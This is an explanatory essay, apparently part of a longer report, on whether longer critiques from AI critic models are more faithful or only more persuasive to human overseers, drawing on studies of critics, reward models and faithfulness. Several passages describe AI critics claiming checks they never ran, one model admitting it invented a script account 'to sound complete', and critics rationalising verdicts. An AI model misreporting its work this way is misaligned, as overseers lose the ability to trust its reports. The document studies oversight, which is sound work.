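# Are longer AI critiques more faithful, or only more convincing to human overseers?

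## Critics, verdicts and written checks

An AI critic is a language model that judges a piece of work, usually another model's. The work might be a summary, a mathematical proof or a change to a program. The critic's decision, called the verdict, can be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two answers. Most critics also write a critique, which explains their reasons. The overseer is the person who decides whether to rely on the verdict.

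Developers build critics because human attention is limited. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully check themselves "scalable oversight", and critique is one of the proposed methods. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside debate, in which two models argue before a judge, and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check.

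Suppose a programmer asks for a function that averages a list of numbers and returns zero if the list is empty. A model writes four lines of Python:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A critic reviews a function and returns the verdict "correct" with this critique: "I read the specification, traced the input 2, 4, 9 and got 5 as expected, ran the tests, and considered the empty list." The critique contains four stated checks, which are verification steps the critic claims to have made. A performed check is a step the critic actually carried out, whether or not the critique mentions it. Researchers call a critique faithful when it reports the factors and steps that produced the verdict. Here the function is correct, so the verdict would be right even if the critic had never run a test. An overseer who has only the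 code, the verdict and the critique can't tell whether the critic ran the tests, or whether the critique is faithful.

### What people use critics for

The most direct use of critiques is to help a person find flaws while leaving the decision to that person. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique, a single line, is that the answer leaves out the video game in which the story takes place. Anyone with the story can confirm this in seconds, because its last words are "Minecraft Steve".

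In other setups, the critic replaces the human judge. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, and developers use one when they have too many answers for people to read. In a common method called best-of-N, a model generates N solutions to a problem, a judge scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge" only for the simplest kind of model judge, an off-the-shelf model that is prompted to verify an answer and gets no extra training.

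Critics also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Older reward models output only a number. A generative reward model writes its reasons first and then gives a score or a preference. *Think-RM* (2025) formalises the output as a reasoning text R paired with a preference s.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues give an example of how writing out the reasons can help a verifier catch an error. In a math problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and instead pays $10 a month for Netflix, plus $10 each for Hulu and Disney Plus, with 20% off those two for taking both. A model's solution missed the word "each", priced the pair at $8, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A score-only verifier rated this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote out the steps, noted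 that the pair should cost $20 × 0.8 = $16, and gave the solution 0.0015.

The mechanics of that score matter for everything that follows. The verifier receives the problem x and the solution y and generates a text of reasons v. It then meets the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes":

score = p(Yes | x, y, v)

In practice, Zhang and colleagues averaged this over 32 separately generated texts, because any single one can contain mistakes. The reasons are part of the input from which the model computes its verdict, so they can influence it, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they do. A model could compute "No" almost entirely from x and y and give v very little weight.

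A critic that suits one of these jobs may suit another badly. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used for training should catch as many mistakes as possible and can afford to be over-sensitive, while a reviewer that people read has to earn their trust. For the human-facing kind they want findings that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human verification) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

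Each additional comment has to be useful enough to justify the time somebody spends checking it. The formula covers only comments that report a problem, and an approval like the one for the averaging function reports none. The worry with approvals is over-reliance, which Trębacz and colleagues call "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### What the overseer gets to see

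A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before answering. In the earlier systems it was part of the reply. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues prompted it with the instruction "Let's verify step by step", and anyone who read the verdict could also read the steps.

That changed with the reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. This kind of reasoning, usually called thinking text, sits in a separate block before the reply. OpenAI chose to show o1 users a model-written summary of it and withhold the original. Other developers have also moved towards summaries. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's developer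 documentation now describes the visible text as "never the raw chain of thought", and many models return an empty field by default.

A critic built on a current model may produce several pages of thinking text about the averaging function, and the overseer may get all of it, a summary, or only the one-sentence critique. A model also writes the summary, and the overseer can't compare it with the original. The critique is the only text the critic writes for the overseer, and often the only text the overseer has.

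### From short comments to long reasoning

The research that led to today's AI critics goes back at least to 2022, when Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of summaries. They then asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws.

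A count like that can't distinguish better reviewing from gullibility, because a labeler who accepts every suggestion also ends up with a longer list. Saunders and colleagues therefore included summaries in which the writer had planted a flaw. Labelers assisted by model critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted labelers found it 27% of the time. The paper's introduction describes this as 50% more often, but the two percentages, each with a standard error of five points, give an increase nearer two-thirds. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted labelers, so the lists got longer without getting noticeably worse.

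Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw in writing. The models were worse at describing flaws, and there was no clear trend of larger models closing the gap. The researchers took this to mean that the models had relevant knowledge they did not include in their critiques. This is an early hint that a model's written critique may not match the knowledge behind its verdict.

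OpenAI next studied critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained on human ratings of critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded each one, and then rated competing critiques of the altered code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases.

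CriticGPT also showed what length can cost. The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to catch a given bug, and the likelier it was to include nitpicks and bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a dial. Their search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

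where a highlight is a quoted passage of code with a comment attached. Across the four settings they tried, CriticGPT's critiques ran from two highlights on average to five. Higher settings missed fewer real problems and raised more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would serve human reviewers best. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments, and who commonly deleted some of them, caught about as many bugs as the critic alone with fewer inventions.

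An overseer can check an invented bug, because the comment names a line and a competent reader can look there and find nothing wrong. "I ran the tests" is a claim about the critic's own conduct, so reading the code can't confirm or refute it. The issue hardly arose with CriticGPT, which worked from a question and an answer and wrote comments on them. The Codex reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can open the whole repository and execute code, so if it says it ran the tests, that may well be true.

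Since 2025, much of the work on critics has used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before they judge. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges this way at Meta and found that the models learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and re-check the responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first trained a model to imitate long reasoning written by stronger models, then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the human label and −1 if it didn't. During reinforcement learning, the responses of their 14-billion-parameter model first got shorter and then longer again. When they skipped the imitation stage, responses grew steadily throughout training. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a critic for the work of coding agents, uses the same kind of reward, with +1 for a YES on work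 that passes its tests or a NO on work that fails them.

Such a reward does not depend on the critic's reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Their critic lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The main part of its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is a human expert's score. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 because of a gap in one step, a critic that also gave 0.5 but reported a non-existent gap instead would still receive the maximum, 1 − 0 = 1. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to rate whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

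The stated reasons seem to have improved with no change in how often the verdicts were right, which would be odd if the two were closely linked. This result should be read with some caution, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The checking model compares the listed problems with the proof but has no access to how the critic arrived at its score, so it tests whether the reasons are true, not whether they are the critic's actual reasons.

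Recchia and colleagues designed their datasets to grade a critic separately on whether it labels a solution correct or flawed and on whether it names the error that human experts found. One subset consists entirely of arguments that classify a program correctly but misidentify its error.

### Three meanings of "longer"

People who say that critics have become longer-winded may mean that they produce more thinking text, write wordier critiques, or state more checks. These changes can occur separately, as the averaging function example shows. The critic could reason for 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and publish the same sentence as before, so the overseer would see no difference. It could write "I carefully read the specification in full", which adds words but no check. Or it could add "tried negative numbers", which would raise the number of stated checks from four to five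 with only three more words.

Experiments differ in which of these three kinds of length they measure, often with little comment. McAleese and colleagues counted highlights, which is close to counting claims. Chen and colleagues set token limits from 512 to 8,192, and because their critic puts its reasoning and evaluation into a single output, the limits cover thinking text and critique together. A finding about one kind of length doesn't necessarily apply to another. For example, if extra thinking makes verdicts more accurate, it doesn't follow that wordier critiques deserve more trust.

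Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Length Scaling* that builders of generative reward models have mostly just made the text longer. They distinguish breadth (covering more criteria) from depth (more substantial reasoning behind a given judgement). For the averaging function, a check on negative numbers would add breadth. Working through the sum and the division for 2, 4, 9 line by line would add depth and give the overseer arithmetic to verify. Neither kind of addition would support the critic's statement that it ran the tests, because a critic can expand that statement to a full paragraph, with the number of tests and the time they took, whether or not it ran any.

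## What it means for a critique to be faithful, correct or convincing

Suppose the critic in the averaging example expands "ran the tests" into a full paragraph, and an overseer who had been hesitating now approves the code. The longer critique convinced the overseer, but the function may still be wrong, and the paragraph may not describe how the critic reached its verdict. In everyday speech, "a good explanation" can mean one that is convincing, correct or faithful.

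Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility and stresses that an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the model was right.

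Jacovi and Goldberg also said that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, though many later studies do. People who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. So if an overseer thinks a critique reads like the work of a careful reviewer, that is evidence only of its plausibility.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

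A verdict is correct if it fits the work, for example if the critic says "correct" and the function meets its specification. Reasons are sound if they are true and support the verdict. A critic can easily give a correct verdict without sound reasons, because there are only two possible verdicts and a random guess is right half the time.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested whether models that rightly call a hardware design buggy also identify the real defect. The designs were written as code. Two model judges compared the reviewing model's explanation with the real defect in 1,309 such cases, and 94% of the explanations named it. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%, so for almost half of the designs it rightly flagged, its explanation named the wrong fault or was too vague to count. A reviewer that rejects most designs will flag most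 of the buggy ones, even if it can't identify what is wrong with them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models correctly chose the better of two answers, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small RM-R1 model. The paper counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human annotator's reasons closely enough, so some critiques counted as flawed may have given a different good reason.

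A case from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, shows that such comparisons can't settle whether a critique is faithful. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the human expert preferred. According to o3, the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winner for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", which is only the response's own claim. The paper credits o3 with counting the characters, but that is an inference from what o3 wrote, and o3 could have estimated the length instead. The reason o3-mini gave is poor but may well be faithful, since the label may be what determined its choice.

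### Three claims inside "faithful"

When an overseer takes a critique to be faithful, they are relying on three claims:

1. The critic performed the checks it states, with the results it gives.
2. The verdict depended on those checks. Had they come out differently, the critic would have given another verdict, or at least been less confident.
3. The critique leaves out nothing important that moved the verdict.

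A critique can be unfaithful in any one of three ways. Suppose a critic cites tests in judging an averaging function correct, and the function carries a comment reading "approved by the lead engineer". The critic might never have run the tests. It might have run them but given the comment so much weight that it would have written "correct" even if they had failed. Or it might have used the test results properly but also let the comment decide a close case, without mentioning it.

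The second and third claims closely resemble ones made in research on chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four properties of a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on them, and the account must be complete. The fourth property is soundness, which they say is not strictly required because a model can reason badly. It seems cleaner to leave soundness out of faithfulness, as the o3-mini case suggests, but usage varies. *FACT-E* (2026), for example, counts erroneous steps as failures of faithfulness.

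Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more mathematical version. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer. For a critic, P contains the work under review and A is the verdict. They ask for three things:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the reasoning is known
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer
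- necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer

Jia and colleagues call sufficiency and necessity logically independent. Sufficiency is easy for a critic to achieve, because a critique that ends "so the function is correct" makes the verdict perfectly predictable, however the critic arrived at it. Necessity corresponds to the second claim above. To establish it, someone has to alter the text and see what happens to the verdict, because reading alone is not enough.

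None of the three formulas covers the claim that the critic performed its checks. The omission is harmless in mathematics, where writing "2 + 4 + 9 = 15, and 15 / 3 = 5" more or less is doing the check, but a critic can write "I ran the tests" without running them. Even in arithmetic, a model can misdescribe how it got its answer. Barez and colleagues recount a study in which researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other features that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in schools.

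The word "important" in the third claim is vague. A model's verdict depends on an enormous computation, and no readable critique could list everything that went into it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and proposed that researchers measure degrees of it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further and argue that an omitted factor may show only that an explanation is incomplete, and that what it includes could still be true to the model's reasoning. They took texts that had failed one common test, which looks for mention of a planted hint, and gave them other tests of faithfulness. For some models, more than half of the texts passed. Part of this disagreement is about what "faithful" means, and it is more useful for an overseer to know which of the three claims failed than to have a single label.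 For the third claim, a workable standard is to count a factor as important if removing it would have changed the verdict or substantially changed the critic's confidence.

### Rationalisation and broken chains

A rationalisation is a set of reasons composed to fit a verdict that something else had already settled. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, which is close to rationalisation, the model constructs its steps to justify a predetermined answer. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. An example would be a critique that jumps from "the function has four lines" to "so it handles empty lists".

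Shen and colleagues collected reasoning texts from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two experts labelled each text by reading it.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Nearly a quarter of the right answers had reasoning labelled unfaithful, and almost half of the wrong answers had reasoning labelled faithful. The second group is useful to an overseer, because when a critique faithfully shows bad reasoning, the overseer has a good reason to reject its verdict.

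However, the labels come from the kind of human reading that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against, and some are hard to defend. In one example, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It reasons that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for anything, and picks the right option. The experts marked this reasoning unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although each step follows from the one before. The table is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between right answers and orderly-looking reasons than of one between right answers and faithful reasons.

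### Four hard cases

In the simplest hard case, the critic reaches the right verdict but invents the checks behind it. For example, it approves the averaging function after a quick look and describes tests it never ran. This does no harm the first time, but the overseer now thinks the critic tests more than it does and will assume the same about the next function, which may have a bug that only a test would reveal.

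A padded critique can be entirely faithful, though it takes the overseer longer to read. Suppose the critic spends two pages tracing 2, 4, 9 through the code, explaining what a list is, and working out the same average in two ways, and every step contributed to the verdict. All three claims hold. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose not to penalise such wordiness. They score reasoning on legibility (a person can follow it) and coverage (it includes every step a person would need to reach the same output), and say that neither is faithfulness. Padding lowers these scores only when it makes the reasoning hard to follow or buries the necessary steps.

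The third case is harder to judge. The critic reads the four lines, is almost certain they are correct, and then runs the tests, which pass. If an experimenter deletes the test results from the critic's reasoning, the verdict stays "correct", which suggests that the tests had little or no effect on it. If the experimenter instead changes "passed" to "failed" and the critic switches to "incorrect", the verdict does depend on the tests. The second experiment is fairer here because an honest recheck, unlike a rationalisation, could have overturned the verdict. Barez and colleagues similarly treat a step as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer after someone replaces the step with its negation. A fully faithful critique would also mention that the critic was nearly sure before it ran the tests.

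Finally, suppose the code lacks the two lines that handle an empty list, and a critic writes, "Fails on an empty list, because it divides by zero." If the critic rejected the code because of that fault, this one sentence is faithful, sound and correct, and the overseer can confirm it in seconds. A longer critique would add little. One sentence can't do the same for an approval, which rests on the critic having looked in several places and found nothing. The case for long critiques is therefore stronger for approvals than for rejections, but approvals also give the overseer the least to inspect.

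### The argument from length and its rival

The case for trusting longer critiques more goes like this:

1. A longer critique states more checks.
2. The critic performed the checks it states.
3. The checks it performed settled the verdict.
4. So the reader of a longer critique sees more of what settled the verdict.

The first premise is false of padding, which adds words without adding checks.

Documented failures already count against the second premise. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked ten reports in which AI agents said they had fixed a piece of code. For four of them, a search did not find both the named code and a place that calls it. Ten is a tiny sample, and half of those failures involved a wrong location, so some of the fixes may exist elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a single session in which Claude Fable 5 gave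 accurate tables of results and, in the same confident tone, an account of a script that it had made up. When the user challenged it, the model wrote that it had invented such statements "to sound complete". That explanation is itself a self-report, but the second premise is risky because a model can mix real and invented work in this way.

Lucky verdicts are a problem for the third premise. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined the reasoning behind judges' verdicts and separated real verification, such as tracing code or building a counterexample, from shortcuts, such as restating a debater's claim as though it were a check. With a weak Qwen judge, they classed between 30% and 75% of the correct rejections as lucky, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. Something other than checking must have produced those rejections, unless the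 judge did checks that it never wrote down.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the reader sees more of what settled the verdict. The reader could still miss what mattered most. For example, a critique would satisfy every premise if it reported eight checks that did affect the verdict but left out a comment from the lead engineer that affected it more.

The rival argument starts from the reader:

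1. Readers give credit for length.
2. They can't check the content.
3. Training favours whatever readers give credit for.
4. So longer critiques will be more convincing whether or not they are more faithful.

Its first premise is less secure than it looks. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, yet accepted no more of the AI's advice than they did without them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Generic explanation-like text unrelated to the question made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. Text has to seem to support the answer before judges credit it, and length alone may not be enough.

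The second premise is too broad. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) could compare the AI's explanations with evidence, and some said the explanations helped them spot its mistakes. A longer critique can expose more errors if it makes claims about the work that the reader can check. The premise is much more plausible for claims about the critic's own conduct.

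The usual training reward depends only on the verdict, as with RM-R1, so it favours neither persuasive nor faithful critiques. But some critics, including CriticGPT, learned from human ratings of their critiques, and the third premise applies most strongly to them.

A longer critique can be both more faithful and more convincing, because faithfulness depends on what caused the verdict, while convincingness depends on the critique's effect on the reader. For example, a critic could report eight checks instead of four, having performed all eight and used them to reach its verdict. The longer critique would show the overseer more of what determined the verdict, but it might also reassure them so much that they stop looking for a bug that all eight checks missed.

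### Persuasion without discrimination

In an invented example of how to tell whether longer critiques help, an overseer reviews 100 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, first with short critiques and then with long ones.

| | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | 40 points | 30 points |
| All verdicts accepted | 60% | 75% |

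The long critiques are more convincing, since acceptance has risen from 60% to 75%. But the overseer has not become better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts has shrunk by ten points, and the share of accepted verdicts that are right has dropped from two-thirds (80 of 120) to 60% (90 of 150).

An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 verdicts from the critic are right. With short critiques, the overseer accepts 720 right verdicts and rejects 60 wrong ones, making 780 good decisions. With long critiques, the overseer accepts 810 right verdicts and rejects 40 wrong ones, making 850 good decisions. The overseer's accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, but the number of wrong verdicts it accepts also rises, from 40 to 60.

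The shrinking gap needs some care too, because it mixes an overseer's general willingness to accept with their ability to tell verdicts apart. Signal detection theory, which Cai and colleagues apply to their model judges, separates the two. With R for the share of right verdicts accepted and W for the share of wrong ones,

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to accept. In the invented example d′ barely moves, from 1.09 to 1.03, while c drops from −0.29 to −0.77. Most of what the long critiques did was to make the overseer say yes more often.

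Cai and colleagues found much the same pattern in their judges. When they attached an ordinary justification to each answer, the judges rejected 30% of wrong answers on average, down from 42%, and 13% of right answers, down from 23%. The average criterion c fell by 0.39, and d′ did not clearly change.

People can react in a similar way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 participants GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, but no style of explanation made their decisions significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right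 ones. Both studies compare some explanation with none, so they don't show what happens when an existing critique gets longer.

Even if longer critiques helped overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones, that wouldn't prove the critiques faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

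## Does longer reasoning produce better verdicts?

Critics that reason before they judge often give more accurate verdicts than critics that answer immediately, and this is the best argument for long critiques. Accuracy here means the share of verdicts that match a known right answer or a human expert's choice. Most of the experiments vary the reasoning text, and in some the critic writes no critique.

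### Why writing steps can help

A language model writes one token at a time and runs the same fixed number of processing layers for each. A critic that has to answer "correct" or "incorrect" straight away must finish its check within those layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can use what it has already written to compute each new token. When checking the averaging function on the input 2, 4, 9, for example, it can write "the sum is 15" and then divide 15 by 3. This should matter most for long checks in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as tracing a loop through fifty rounds.

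Thinking also uses more computation, but that alone does not seem to explain why it improves verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, with thinking switched on and off and the prompt unchanged. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy from 79% to 90% and used 1.8 times as much computation. Combining several verdicts from the same model without thinking used three times as much and added about one point. Computation seems to help far more when later steps can build on earlier ones.

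### Judges with thinking on and off

The gain was uneven. The 4-billion-parameter judge already scored 95% on ordinary chat, so it had little room to improve there. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on the hard chat pairs and from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and on safety even with thinking, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

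Safety was an exception for the larger models too. The 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95% without thinking when it had a written rubric for what counts as a proper refusal, but only 88% with thinking and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgements depending on a policy, which a judge can't deduce and has to be given.

They also tested whether the judge would change its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, labelled one as the work of a "Human Expert", or padded the worse answer with extra words. Averaged over six such tests, the judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. Padding changed the most verdicts, with the judge keeping 83% with thinking and 74% without. Thinking made the judge slightly less consistent in one case, when they added identity labels to hard chat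 pairs. Consistency also matters less than accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

A newer comparison found a larger gain. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. The model scored 65.6% without thinking and 84.0% with it. The first score averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, while the second uses a single order. The single-order score without thinking is 62.9%, so the gain is between 18 and 21 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a much stronger judge to begin with, gained 9 points on the same pairs.

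Longer reasoning helped much less on other tasks. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges with thinking on and off on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks. The effect of thinking ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7. The paper concludes that thinking "usually improves performance", and four of the five judges did improve, but the sampling error on each score is roughly a point.

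| Judge | Test | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | RewardBench, hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | RewardBench, reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | LLMBar (following instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Legal tasks | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal tasks | 76.6% | 75.7% |

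Reasoning had no measurable effect on how well GPT-5.6 judged helpfulness, where there is no answer to derive. The correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it.

These tasks seem to differ in whether the judge can reach the answer by reasoning alone. Huang and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer, which raised Qwen3-14B from 78% to 86% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 87% to 92%, although thinking had added less than a point for either. Legal questions often depend on a particular statute, and a judge that hasn't learned the statute probably can't derive it by reasoning.

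On JudgeBench, judges given a reference answer mostly did not need to work out the solution themselves. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a single pass and write no text. When GPT-5.6 supplied one short reference answer per question, 11 of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%, which was not statistically different from GPT-5.6's score when it did its own reasoning.

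### Verdicts forced from unfinished reasoning

Qwen3.5-4B's score of 84.0% mostly measures how well the model judges when its reasoning is cut short. The model had a budget of 4,000 tokens, and if it hadn't given a verdict by then, the software ended its reasoning and required an answer. This happened for 63% of the JudgeBench verdicts.

On JudgeBench, the interruption seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, and unforced verdicts 86.0%. The model may usually have settled on an answer well before the cut-off and then gone over it again, or its half-finished work may have been enough for a good guess. If the first explanation is right, much of the text after the model settled on an answer didn't affect the verdict. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

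On the other tests, the forced verdicts were clearly less accurate, at 71% against 90% on LLMBar and 78% against 90% on RewardBench 2. Interrupting the model may not have caused the whole 19-point gap on LLMBar, because the pairs on which it ran out of room were probably harder, and it might have got many of them wrong with any amount of time. To measure the effect of stopping early, somebody would have to run the same pairs again with a higher limit.

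### Hard items draw longer reasoning

This is a problem for any study that lets the critic choose its own length and then compares its long reasoning with its short reasoning. Hard items tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong verdicts, so length can look harmful even where it helps. Here is an invented case with 200 items:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 82% |
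| Long reasoning | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 67% |

Long reasoning does better on both easy and hard items, but it looks 15 points worse overall because the critic mostly used it on hard items. But if a critic stops reasoning early on items it can't handle, its short reasoning will look worse than it is.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the length themselves. The on/off comparisons above did this by having the same judge evaluate the same items with and without thinking, so difficulty can't explain the difference. But they only compare some thinking with none, so they don't show whether 5,000 tokens are better than 1,000.

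*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) provides evidence across a range of reasoning lengths, but it is observational. The task differs a little from checking another model's work. Each model receives a flawed request for a recommendation, such as one for a large-print book when the catalogue doesn't list print sizes, and has to notice the flaw without being told to look. Three model judges then score whether the answer mentions the flaw, identifies its cause and handles it sensibly. For seven models whose thinking text was available, Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten equal groups by the length of that text.

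| Length of thinking text | Median tokens | Answer mentions the flaw | Full marks for cause and handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 930 | 56% | 47% |
| Third tenth | 1,691 | 61% | 48% |
| Seventh tenth | 2,828 | 63% | 39% |
| Longest tenth | 4,855 | 39% | 18% |

Taken at face value, the results show that longer reasoning helps a model notice flaws up to a point and then makes it worse at noticing them, while critique quality starts to fall at much shorter lengths. The paper calls the drop at the longest lengths an "overthinking penalty".

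Difficulty seems to explain part of that drop. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model, the type of flaw, the dataset, and the length of the request and its accompanying information, the drop disappeared, and the estimated detection rate rose from 55% for fairly short thinking to 59% and then 60% for very long thinking. Much of this change may come from adjusting for the type of flaw. Models mentioned the flaw in only 10% of requests that left out something essential, compared with 77% of those that asked for unavailable information. If requests of the first type also draw long reasoning, they would make up much of the longest group and lower its unadjusted detection rate.

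Quality still declined after the adjustment, with full marks falling from 50% to 43% to 23%. The paper describes quality as peaking at intermediate lengths, which fits the unadjusted figures. In the adjusted curve, however, full marks peak at about 184 tokens, far below the typical length of even the shortest group, so quality falls across nearly the whole range.

I would still hesitate to blame the thinking.

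The adjustment accounts for the type of flaw but not for how hard each request was within its type. Each response was also capped at 6,000 tokens, so a model that used 5,000 for thinking may have had little room left for its answer.

### Longer reasoning of the wrong kind

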